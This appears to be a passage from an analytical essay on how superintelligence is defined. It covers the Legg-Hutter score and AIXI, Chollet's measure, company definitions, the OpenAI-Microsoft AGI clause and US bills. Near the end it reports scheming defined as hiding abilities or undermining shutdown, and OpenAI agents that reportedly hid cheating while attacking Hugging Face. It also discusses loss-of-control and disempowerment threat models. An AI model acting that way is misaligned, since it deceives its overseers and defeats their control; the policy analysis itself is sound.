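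It also matters which 3 domains are the exceptions. If they are wine tasting, limericks and croquet tactics, few people would object to calling the system superintelligent, but if they are learning new skills, planning over several years and noticing its own mistakes, the system might be unable to finish any large project without help. Morris and colleagues ask whether some tasks, such as learning, should be compulsory at certain levels. A list of compulsory tasks would be more informative than a percentage, though its writers would have to agree on what to include.

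Physical work is the largest possible exception. Bostrom's definition concerns cognitive performance, and Morris and colleagues say physical skills add to generality but aren't required. Neither definition therefore requires a system to pass the "coffee test", in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Genewein and colleagues are less consistent, defining AGI by cognitive tasks but ASI by "virtually all tasks and domains of human activity". That would seem to include physical work such as plumbing, although they leave robotics out of their discussion. The boundary between cognitive and physical work is also unclear. Surgery involves both, so a system that could plan an operation perfectly but not perform it would pass or fail depending on how the examiners divided the task.

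Social skills are harder to exclude. Bostrom listed them in 1998, and Morris and colleagues want tests of how well a system understands people's minds. Good scores on such tests are evidence of that understanding, but they don't show that a system could calm a riot or hold a political party together for ten years. Some social tasks also depend on who performs them. A widow may want to talk to someone who has lost a husband, and an AI hasn't, even if it finds exactly the right words. Unless a definition leaves these tasks out or accepts them as permanent exceptions, no machine can ever meet it.

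### Is there only one scale?

Erler and Müller observe that the usual account of superintelligence starts from general human intelligence and treats "super" intelligence as "more of the same". One could object that this assumes machines will progress along a human scale, when they may be capable in quite different ways. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that people differ too much in education, culture and access to tools for "human" to be a fixed point of comparison, and that human abilities suit the narrow range of situations people have had to deal with. It concludes that "human-level" is only "a sociological comparison".

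Bostrom's definition compares a system with people one domain at a time. A system that is better in every domain comes out ahead however one weights them, so no common scale is needed. If there are exceptions, the result can depend on the weights. Suppose people score 5 in each of 20 domains, while a system scores 10 in 17 of them and 2 in the other 3. With equal weights, the system's average is 8.8. If the 3 weak domains carry 70 percent of the weight, its average is 4.4, and people are ahead. The word "virtually" in the definition allows such exceptions, so the problem of a common scale returns, at least for anyone who thinks the exceptions are very important.

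The scale of intelligence need not end with people. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) calls it parochial to put a mouse at one end and Einstein at the other, and Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Morris and colleagues also allow for abilities that have no human counterpart, such as talking with animals or reading thoughts from brain signals. An ASI with these abilities would outperform everyone, because no person has them. But they are hard to include in a measurement. The formula for z divides by the spread of human scores, which is zero when every person scores zero.

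The comparison is indeed sociological, but for many purposes people need a sociological comparison. An employer who wants to know whether a system can replace its staff should compare the system with ordinary skilled workers. A government may want to know whether its agencies could still detect and stop a system that misbehaved, and it should compare the system with a large organisation that has the latest tools. Neither comparison measures intelligence in a way that would apply equally to people, machines and aliens. For such a measure, Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score, which averages a system's performance over every task a computer could set, with no human baseline.

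## Superintelligence as a score over all possible tasks

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter devised the Legg-Hutter score to measure the intelligence of a fly, a person or a machine on a single scale. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared ten definitions of intelligence by psychologists and others and found a common core, the ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

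### The formula

Legg and Hutter describe every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, winning a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The same description fits chess or running a shop.

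The agent's score is the sum, over every environment μ in the set E, of

2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- **π** is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses an action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, including its rule for giving rewards.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
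- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short program can print it, while a trillion random digits usually have no description much shorter than themselves.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The weights are necessary because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next. The weights give an advantage to agents that, like most people, try the simpler pattern first.

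A specialised system does badly on this measure. Deep Blue scores below a very basic program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because that program can exploit easy patterns in many environments and Deep Blue can only play chess. If the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits, perfect play adds at most 2^(−1000) to the score, or about 10^(−301). Legg and Hutter do not know where people would fall on the scale. They suggest that people may not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing signals from the human senses.

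### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, with the weights given above. After each observation, it shifts weight away from the environments that don't fit what it observed. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

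This makes AIXI the best agent on average, but not in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for a yes and loses it for a no. After a few rounds, any sensible player says yes every time. In the thirteenth round, however, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive, while AIXI would probably be killed. Saying yes was still the intelligent choice, given what the player could know.

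Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment. Confirming that a description is the shortest requires knowing that no shorter program ever produces the same result. Some of the shorter programs may run forever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do. Even if K were known, working through every possible future would take an impossible amount of computing.

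AIXI is still the upper end of the scale in a precise sense, because no agent scores higher and real programs can approach its score. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for any margin, some program scores within that margin of AIXI. The program could be a huge table of AIXI's actions up to some fixed number of steps, though there is no general method for filling in the table. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, report that some algorithms get closer to AIXI as they receive more computing power. However, the brute-force versions of these algorithms need very rapid growth in computing power for steady gains in intelligence.

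AIXI is an upper limit on how well an agent can learn, not on how much it knows. It begins with no experience, so it would probably lose its first games of chess to Deep Blue. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that one should compare AIXI with a model's training method, or give AIXI the same training data before comparing it with the trained model. The theory also leaves out worlds that contain AIXI itself, because AIXI considers only computable environments and is not computable. Researchers have recently extended the theory to agents that are part of their world and share it with others like them.

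### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, this language is a **reference machine**, an idealised computer that can run any program. Changing the reference machine can change an environment's K, and therefore its weight.

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A does well in the first environment and badly in the third, while agent B does better than A in the second and third. If another description language swaps the lengths of the first and third, the first environment's weight falls to 1/8 and the third's rises to 1/2.

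| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of agent A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
| Reward of agent B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | |
| Weight in the first language | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | A: 0.5875, B: 0.5875 |
| Weight in the second language | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | A: 0.2875, B: 0.7375 |

The two agents score exactly the same in the first language, but B scores more than twice as much as A in the second, even though the agents and environments are unchanged.

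The choice of reference machine can change an environment's weight in the Legg-Hutter score by a large factor, even though a well-known theorem limits its effect on K. Any reference machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so changing the machine changes K by at most the length of the translator. For a string with a complexity of a billion bits, a 100-bit translator makes no practical difference. But the score uses K as an exponent, so a difference of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. The environments with the shortest programs also get most of the weight, and 100 bits is a large change for them.

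Leike and Hutter construct an especially bad language, in which a very short program describes a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a chosen policy, but never rewards it again if it departs from that policy. An AIXI that uses this language starts out almost certain that it is in such a world. It follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so, and therefore never learns that departing from the policy would not end its rewards. If the policy predicts only every third digit of a sequence correctly, so will this AIXI, which is worse than tossing a coin.

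One can therefore build AIXI with a language that makes it score close to the minimum on the original scale. One can also leave AIXI unchanged and choose a test language that gives it a score of almost 0 and some other agent almost 1. With a suitable test language, any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

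One reply is that nobody would choose such a contrived language. Legg and Hutter had already admitted in 2007 that the ranking of agents could change with the reference machine, but they expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. That is plausible, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a simple or natural machine. Markus Müller tried to weight each machine by how easily the others could imitate it, and found that no stable set of weights exists.

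Another proposal is to accept only languages with short translators to and from an agreed reference language. But choosing the reference language raises the same problem, and the rule might not even exclude rigged languages. In Leike and Hutter's construction, if the agent ignores the threat only when it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the translator in one direction is only about ten bits long. The length of the translator in the other direction depends largely on the complexity of the chosen policy, which is low if the policy is to do nothing.

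One can also repair the agent by making it explore more than AIXI does. An agent called BayesExp does this and eventually performs as well as possible on average, whatever the reference machine. To get there, it has to try actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be disastrous. Even with this repair, the score still depends on the language.

Genewein and colleagues repeat the argument about translators but concede that the choice may matter in practice. To address this, they suggest training systems on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This is sensible for building an agent, because enough varied experience can outweigh a bad starting assumption. But people still decide which sources are interesting, so it does not give a measure of intelligence free of human choices.

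### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

No agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that whenever one agent beats another in some environment, there is also an environment that rewards the loser and punishes the winner. Any ranking of agents therefore depends on how much weight each environment is given.

The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, show that any two methods of solving problems do equally well on average over all possible problems, if every problem counts equally. For example, suppose a program is given two binary digits and has to predict the third. If all eight three-digit sequences are equally likely, a 0 and a 1 are equally likely to follow any pair, so every method of prediction is right half the time. But if 000 is three times as likely as 001, a program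 that predicts 0 after 00 will be right 75 percent of the time.

The theorems show that no learning method is better than another without some assumption about which problems will come up. They do not show that general intelligence is impossible, because the world does not produce all logically possible problems equally often. Legg and Hutter make this reply to critics who cite the theorems, pointing out that their measure gives more weight to simple environments. The theorems cannot settle whether that weighting suits our world.

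### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, accepts that our universe does not contain an even mixture of all problems, but takes the theorems as a reason to doubt that any intelligence is universal. He argues that human intelligence is adapted to a fairly narrow range of problems. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule. They handle two-dimensional puzzles well, three-dimensional ones much less well, and four-dimensional ones hardly at all.

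Chollet mainly objects to measuring intelligence by performance. Developers can raise a program's performance on a task by building in knowledge of the task or supplying more training data. With unlimited data, a program could solve any video game by storing a vast number of situations, each with a good response, and looking up the closest match. It would play very well but could not learn anything that differed much from its examples.

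Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, it is the average over a chosen range of tasks of

value of the skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knew about the task at the start, and experience is the information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the final test goes beyond what the system practised. Suppose two programs learn the same new game to the same standard. Both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge, but one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990. The formula divides by the total of priors and experience, which is 20 for the first program and 1,000 for the second, so the first is 50 times as intelligent on this task.

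A system could therefore outperform everyone at every task its developers prepared it for and still be less intelligent than a child. In a similar example from Legg and Hutter, if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reprogrammed it.

The two definitions are closer than this contrast suggests, because the Legg-Hutter score also rewards fast learning. An agent that learns slowly misses rewards along the way. But the score gives no credit for starting with less knowledge or using less computing power. Legg and Hutter reject giving credit for using less computing power because a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent merely for having a smaller brain.

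They also disagree about human baselines. Chollet thinks people have to choose the range of tasks and decide what each skill is worth, and that the only sensible range at present is tasks relevant to people. This gives up on a neutral scale. His measure still cannot be computed exactly, because it uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure priors, experience and difficulty. He designed ARC as a test that people could run. It is a set of visual puzzles that require only basic knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Later versions are called ARC-AGI.

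*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that "the sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that the test may measure only skill at one kind of puzzle. It also notes that Chollet's definition does not settle whether an intelligent system must be able to set its own goals.

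Chollet's measure can also mislead someone worried about what a superintelligence might do. A system that can break into any computer network is dangerous even if it needed a thousand times as much training as a human hacker. Learning efficiency matters more for predicting what the system will do in situations it wasn't trained for.

### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, go further than Chollet in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* and reject generality as the goal of AI research. They argue that people think their intelligence is general only because they cannot see their own blind spots. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, who seems brilliant at chess because other people are so bad at it, although it is not difficult to write a program that beats him.

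In place of AGI they propose **superhuman adaptable intelligence**, or SAI. An SAI can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They expect separate specialized systems to do best, with one predicting the shapes of proteins and another folding laundry.

Goldfeder and colleagues call the Legg-Hutter definition "not feasible" and cite the no-free-lunch theorems. But those theorems apply to an average that weights all problems equally, which the Legg-Hutter score does not use. They also argue that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This would be convincing if every task needed its own share, but many tasks have a common structure. Learning arithmetic, for example, helps with both accounting and physics. The paper acknowledges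 that training on related tasks together can improve performance, while training on conflicting ones can reduce it. A scale can also be useful even if nobody can reach the end of it, just as people can compare the speeds of cars although no car can travel at the speed of light.

Their evidence for specialisation is stronger. AlphaFold made a major advance by concentrating on one scientific problem, and many large models send each input to a specialised part of the network. With a fixed budget, a specialist will often beat a generalist at the specialist's own task. But a general system with a much larger budget might still beat the specialist, and a collection of specialists that divides up the work well might still count as general.

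Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected to the argument when LeCun made it in public in 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. They said it confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their answer is persuasive because a standard that assumes unlimited resources is too easy to meet. Even an old home computer could run any learning program if it had unlimited time and memory.

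However, SAI itself requires a great deal of generality. A system that can learn to beat people at any human task is a general learner, even if it specializes each time it learns something. The speed measure is also incomplete, because a system that already has a skill needs no time to learn it. A fair comparison has to control for prior knowledge, as Chollet's measure does. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "useful" undefined, although it determines which tasks count.

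*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) proposes a measure that needs no judgement about usefulness: the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce, divided by the length of the system's description. This ratio falls as a multiplication table gets longer to cover more products, but rises without limit for a short program that can multiply numbers of any length. The measure therefore separates understanding a method from memorising answers, but it cannot identify a superintelligence, because a few lines of code can get an unlimited score on arithmetic.

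### A scale without a threshold

Of these proposals, only the Legg-Hutter score has both a continuous scale and a proven upper limit. Genewein and colleagues rely on the scale when they set their own thresholds for AGI and ASI. They argue that because intelligence is continuous, the exact position of each threshold matters less than a large gap between them.

That is reasonable in a discussion of how AI might progress, but it does not help anyone decide whether a superintelligence has arrived. Nobody knows the actual scores, but suppose people scored 0.60, a new system scored 0.70 and AIXI scored 0.80. The system would be halfway from people to the theoretical limit, but the formula gives no way to tell whether that is far enough to count as superintelligence.

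Legg and Hutter said that their definition was not a practical test. They suggested that a test could generate random programs, use them as environments and weight the results by program length. To avoid computing K, it could use a measure of complexity that also counts running time. José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure in the C-test, in which people complete sequences of letters. The sequence "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. A harder one, "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d", has a complexity of 14 and continues with d. People's results looked reasonable, but the test only requires them to spot patterns, while the full definition also requires them to act and deal with the consequences.

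Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that will act in this one. They suggest that one could count only tasks that interest people now or will in the future, or give those tasks more weight. Counting only those tasks would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI, and either change would require someone to decide which tasks qualify.

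## How AI companies and lawmakers define superintelligence

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in terms of tasks that earn money, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other companies and several lawmakers have since written their own definitions, mostly of superintelligence. Companies use theirs to describe a goal that will attract investors and staff, while lawmakers have to describe something a court could recognise.

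### The companies' definitions

The charter sets a higher bar than most definitions of AGI because it requires a system to outperform people, not only match them. It is also hard to apply, because "most" work could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages. A system that outdid every clerk, driver and cashier but no surgeon or lawyer might pass if work is measured in hours and fail if it is measured in wages. The value of work also changes once machines can do it. Until the middle of the twentieth century, people earned a living by doing sums by hand, which nobody would pay for now. The same system could therefore pass or fail depending on whether work is valued at prices from before or after the system went on sale.

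OpenAI's clearest account of superintelligence is *Governance of superintelligence*, a May 2023 post by Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They meant systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", and thought that within ten years AI might surpass experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Like DeepMind's later definition, their account compares AI with an organisation but does not specify how to measure the organisation. The choice matters because Walmart has about two million employees, while Nvidia has a few tens of thousands but a far higher market value.

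Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" does not define superintelligence, although it calls OpenAI a superintelligence research company. It predicts that systems that arrive at new insights will appear in 2026, and that robots that do tasks in the real world may appear in 2027. These dated predictions are easier to check. Altman also wrote that "in some big sense" ChatGPT was already more powerful than any human who had ever lived. He supported this by pointing to its hundreds of millions of users, so he seems to mean reach, and by that measure a popular search engine would have qualified twenty years ago.

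Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoids the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence". His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* instead describes "powerful AI", which he summarizes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can use a computer in every way a remote worker can. It can work on a task by itself for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to. It also works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and its owner can run millions of copies.

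An examiner could measure the speed, the number of copies and the length of the tasks. The Nobel comparison is less exact. Amodei's example fields are biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing, and the middle three have no Nobel Prize. Anthropic's March 2025 policy recommendations to the White House used an easier standard, "matching or exceeding" Nobel winners rather than being smarter than them.

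Meta used two definitions of superintelligence on the same day in July 2025. On an earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg defined it as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". This is stricter than Bostrom's "virtually all domains", because a system that fell short in even one skill would not qualify. Zuckerberg also published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, about AI that helps people achieve their goals, have adventures and be better friends. A system could do all of this without being better than people at anything.

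In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced "humanist superintelligence", which he described as very advanced AI that always serves people, tends to specialise in particular domains and has limited autonomy. One of his examples was a medical system that diagnoses disease at expert level. Bostrom would call that a domain-specific superintelligence, a class that also includes chess programs. Suleyman's definition also requires good behaviour, so a test of ability alone could not show that a system qualifies.

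Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's company, announced in June 2024 that it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", but did not define "safe" or "superintelligence". In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever compared what he had in mind to a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. This is close to Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency at learning. By Bostrom's standard, such a system would not be a superintelligence when its makers first switched it on, but it might become one after working for some time.

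In 2024 Masayoshi Son told shareholders of SoftBank, the Japanese investment company he heads, that AGI would be one to ten times as smart as a human and artificial superintelligence 10,000 times as smart. SoftBank has put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI.

| Definition | Capabilities | Autonomy | Task scope | Effect in the world | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (AGI) | Outperforms people | High | Most economically valuable work | None stated | None |
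| OpenAI in 2023 (superintelligence) | Exceeds experts | None stated | Most domains | As productive as one of the largest corporations | None |
| Amodei (powerful AI) | Smarter than a Nobel winner, 10 to 100 times as fast | Tasks of up to weeks | Most relevant fields, through a computer | None required | None, but some parts are measurable |
| Zuckerberg (superintelligence) | Surpasses human intelligence | None stated | "Every way" | Helps individuals with their own goals | None |
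| Suleyman (humanist superintelligence) | Very advanced | Limited on purpose | Tends to be specific | Always serves people | None |
| Sutskever (superintelligence) | Learns extremely well | None stated | Any job | Safe | None |
| Son (superintelligence) | 10,000 times as smart as a human | None stated | None stated | None stated | None |

The last column is nearly empty because none of these people was writing a test. Amodei's description would be the easiest to turn into one.

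### What "1000x smarter" could mean

Wang's "1000x smarter" and Son's 10,000 times make sense only on a scale with a true zero and equal steps, which IQ lacks. IQ test designers set the average at 100 and one standard deviation at 15 points, so a score shows where someone ranks among other people. A thousand times the average would be an IQ of 100,000, or 6,660 standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, only about one person in a billion scores more than six standard deviations above the mean.

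Speed does have a true zero, so "1000x" could mean a thousand times as fast as a person. Such a system would finish a working year of 2,000 hours in two hours. "1000x" could also refer to the number of copies, meaning a thousand workers. Both readings are clear, but a thousand people who cannot prove a theorem alone may still be unable to prove it together, and neither reading fits Wang's phrase "in every field".

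Error rates are another possible measure. If an accountant makes one mistake in 100 entries and a program makes one in 100,000, the program's error rate is a thousand times lower. This comparison works for bookkeeping and reading X-rays, but nobody can count the errors in a novel or a foreign policy.

Son has compared the gap between a superintelligence and people to the gap between people and goldfish. Neuron counts are one way to put a number on that gap, but they don't reliably measure intelligence. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly 10,000 times the roughly ten million in a small fish's brain, but an African elephant's brain has about 257 billion, three times as many as a person's.

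The Legg-Hutter score runs from zero to a maximum, which is AIXI's score. If people score more than a thousandth of that maximum, nothing can be a thousand times as intelligent as a person on this scale. If they score less, how many times a person's score a system gets depends on the programming language the examiner chooses.

Son's figures show how imprecise the unit is. In 2023 he predicted an AGI ten times as intelligent as all of humanity put together, but in 2024 he described AGI as at most ten times as smart as a human. Intelligence does not add up across people, so the gap between the two cannot be calculated by multiplying by the world's population of about eight billion, and such figures can only be read as "very much smarter".

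### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft needed a more precise definition of AGI because their licensing deal depended on it. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and had a licence to use its technology, but only technology that came before AGI. OpenAI's board had the right to decide when AGI had arrived. An early declaration would therefore have helped OpenAI and hurt Microsoft, which would have had no licence to the technology that followed.

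In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that the two companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI when it had systems that could generate the maximum profit its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

This definition is operational, since profit can be counted, but profit is a poor measure of what an AI system can do. Apple makes about $100 billion a year, mostly from phones. Profit also depends on competition. If one company owned a system that could do any office job, it could charge almost as much as the wages of the staff it replaced. If five companies owned equally good systems, they would undercut one another and might all earn little, so the same system would count as AGI in one market but not in the other. And because the test concerned what a system was capable of earning, the accounts alone could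 not settle it. Someone would have had to forecast sales, and the two companies had opposing interests in how high that forecast was.

In October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised itself as a more conventional company, it and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI's board would no longer decide alone whether AGI had arrived. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify the declaration. Less now depended on the verdict, because Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models that came after AGI. OpenAI would still share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. The announcement did not name the experts or describe the test they would apply. The new agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own, and Suleyman announced his superintelligence team nine days later.

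In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of its technological progress. The two companies with the most money at stake in a definition of AGI had tried using a board, a profit figure and a panel of experts before settling on a date. A date works for a contract because both sides can easily verify it, but it can't work for a law meant to apply to superintelligence whenever it arrives.

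### The three-part definition in the Senate

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" all three characteristics listed in the bill.

The opening words matter because a model's abilities depend on the software around it. A superintelligence kept offline would probably count, since connecting it to a network is an easy modification. Retraining the model for a month might not count as easy, and the bill sets no limit on time or cost that would settle such cases.

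The first characteristic is autonomy, which means the AI must be able to make a device or program work "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", in pursuit of broad objectives. METR's time horizon could measure part of this, though an evaluator would first have to decide whether "long" means a day or a year. METR's tasks also have clear goals, such as making a piece of software pass its tests. Running a company well is a broader objective in a more open-ended environment, and an evaluator would have to wait years for the result.

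The second is the ability to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks". Most researchers would call this AGI, since a system only has to match people to qualify. The definition also lacks a human baseline, so a system might qualify if Congress meant typical adults but not if it meant the best specialists.

The third requires that the AI "potentially" show the capacity to change or improve its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", and that this pose "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity". An evaluator can test whether a model rewrites its own code or disables a monitor. Seeing it do so would largely settle whether it has the capacity, but no number of negative tests could rule this out, because "potentially" also covers what the model might do in another setting. People must then judge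 whether the risks are unprecedented, and two experts with the same test results could disagree.

The third part of the definition in S. 2938 also means that a machine that outthought everyone at everything would not count as a superintelligence if the company that built it could prove that nobody would ever lose control of it.

No company's duties depend on the definition, which limits the harm these faults do. Developers would have to submit a system for testing by the Department of Energy if training it took more than 10^26 operations, and those who refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The definition applies to the department's reports, which would advise Congress on whether superintelligence was likely to arise and what to do about it, up to nationalisation.

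Training operations are easy to count, but they are only a proxy for capability. If software efficiency triples every year and a system took 10^26 operations to train in 2025, an equally capable system would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later and would no longer need testing.

The department would also estimate the likelihood of "loss-of-control" scenarios and "scheming behavior". The bill defines scheming more concretely, as deceiving the designers or operators, for example by hiding abilities or undermining a shutdown mechanism. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to fit this definition, since they tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). "Loss of control" is much broader and includes any behaviour "contrary to its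 instruction", even if no one could be hurt. It would cover a chatbot that wrote 200 words when asked for 150.

*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a favourable review of the bill by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that a company could train a superintelligence and use it internally without telling the government. The bill would require companies to disclose a system before deploying it, but it counts only access from outside the company as deployment.

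### The campaign for a prohibition

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published in October 2025, describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can develop it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed the statement, and a draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes it.

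This definition is close to Bostrom's and stricter than the one in S. 2938, because it requires a clear margin over all humans. It does not mention autonomy. Andrea Miotti, another campaigner for a ban, goes further in *The AI Ban We Need* and drops "essentially", defining superintelligence as AI that outperforms humans "across all cognitive tasks".

A strict definition of superintelligence suits a petition because it makes clear that the signatories do not object to translation software, but in a law it would make the ban apply too late. A company could legally train systems that beat everyone at 90 and then 95 percent of tasks. The ban would apply only once a system beat everyone at all of them, by which time the system the law was meant to prevent would already exist. A ban on development has to cover systems that are not yet superintelligent, so someone has to predict which ones will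 lead to superintelligence.

The two conditions for lifting the ban are easier to test than the definition, because pollsters could survey scientists and the public. The pollsters would still need to know what percentage makes a consensus "broad" or buy-in "strong".

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 in the Senate, in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), gives two alternative definitions. The first repeats the second part of the Hawley–Blumenthal definition almost word for word, but requires the system to match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains or tasks" instead of most of them. The other covers systems with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing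 or undermining the US government.

The bill seems narrower than the summary on the first point. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes it as covering systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Many products that match people at a broad range of tasks, but don't beat them at most, would be legal under that definition and banned under the summary's. On the other point the bill goes further than the summary, because it includes humanity's destruction as well as its disempowerment, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

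Meeting either definition is enough here, whereas S. 2938 requires a system to have all three characteristics. A chatbot that outperformed people at most mental work would be illegal even if it only answered questions. So would a narrow program that could design a plague and arrange its release, though it might lack ordinary skills such as writing a letter. Bostrom would not call that program a superintelligence, but anyone who wants a ban because of the danger has good reason to include it.

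Nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. Evaluators can use closed networks and volunteers to test whether it can do parts of the task, such as breaking into computers, copying itself, earning money or persuading strangers. They can also ask it for a plan and have experts judge the plan. Whether these abilities add up to disempowering humanity depends on the system's power as well as its intelligence. "Undermining" a government would take much less, and a few thousand convincing fake accounts might be enough.

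The bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, so that it applies before superintelligence is reached. It lists six, including a system's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). One trait is enough to make a system illegal. A poker program that bluffs has some ability to deceive humans, and in 2019 researchers used about $150 worth of computing to train one that beat professionals.

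Del Schlangen makes a more serious objection in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason. The first trait on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. In their own press release, the sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. By the sponsors' account, then, the ban would apply to AI that the leading companies already have. It would cover anyone who developed, possessed or funded such a system, including for internal use, which closes the gap that MIRI found in the earlier bill.

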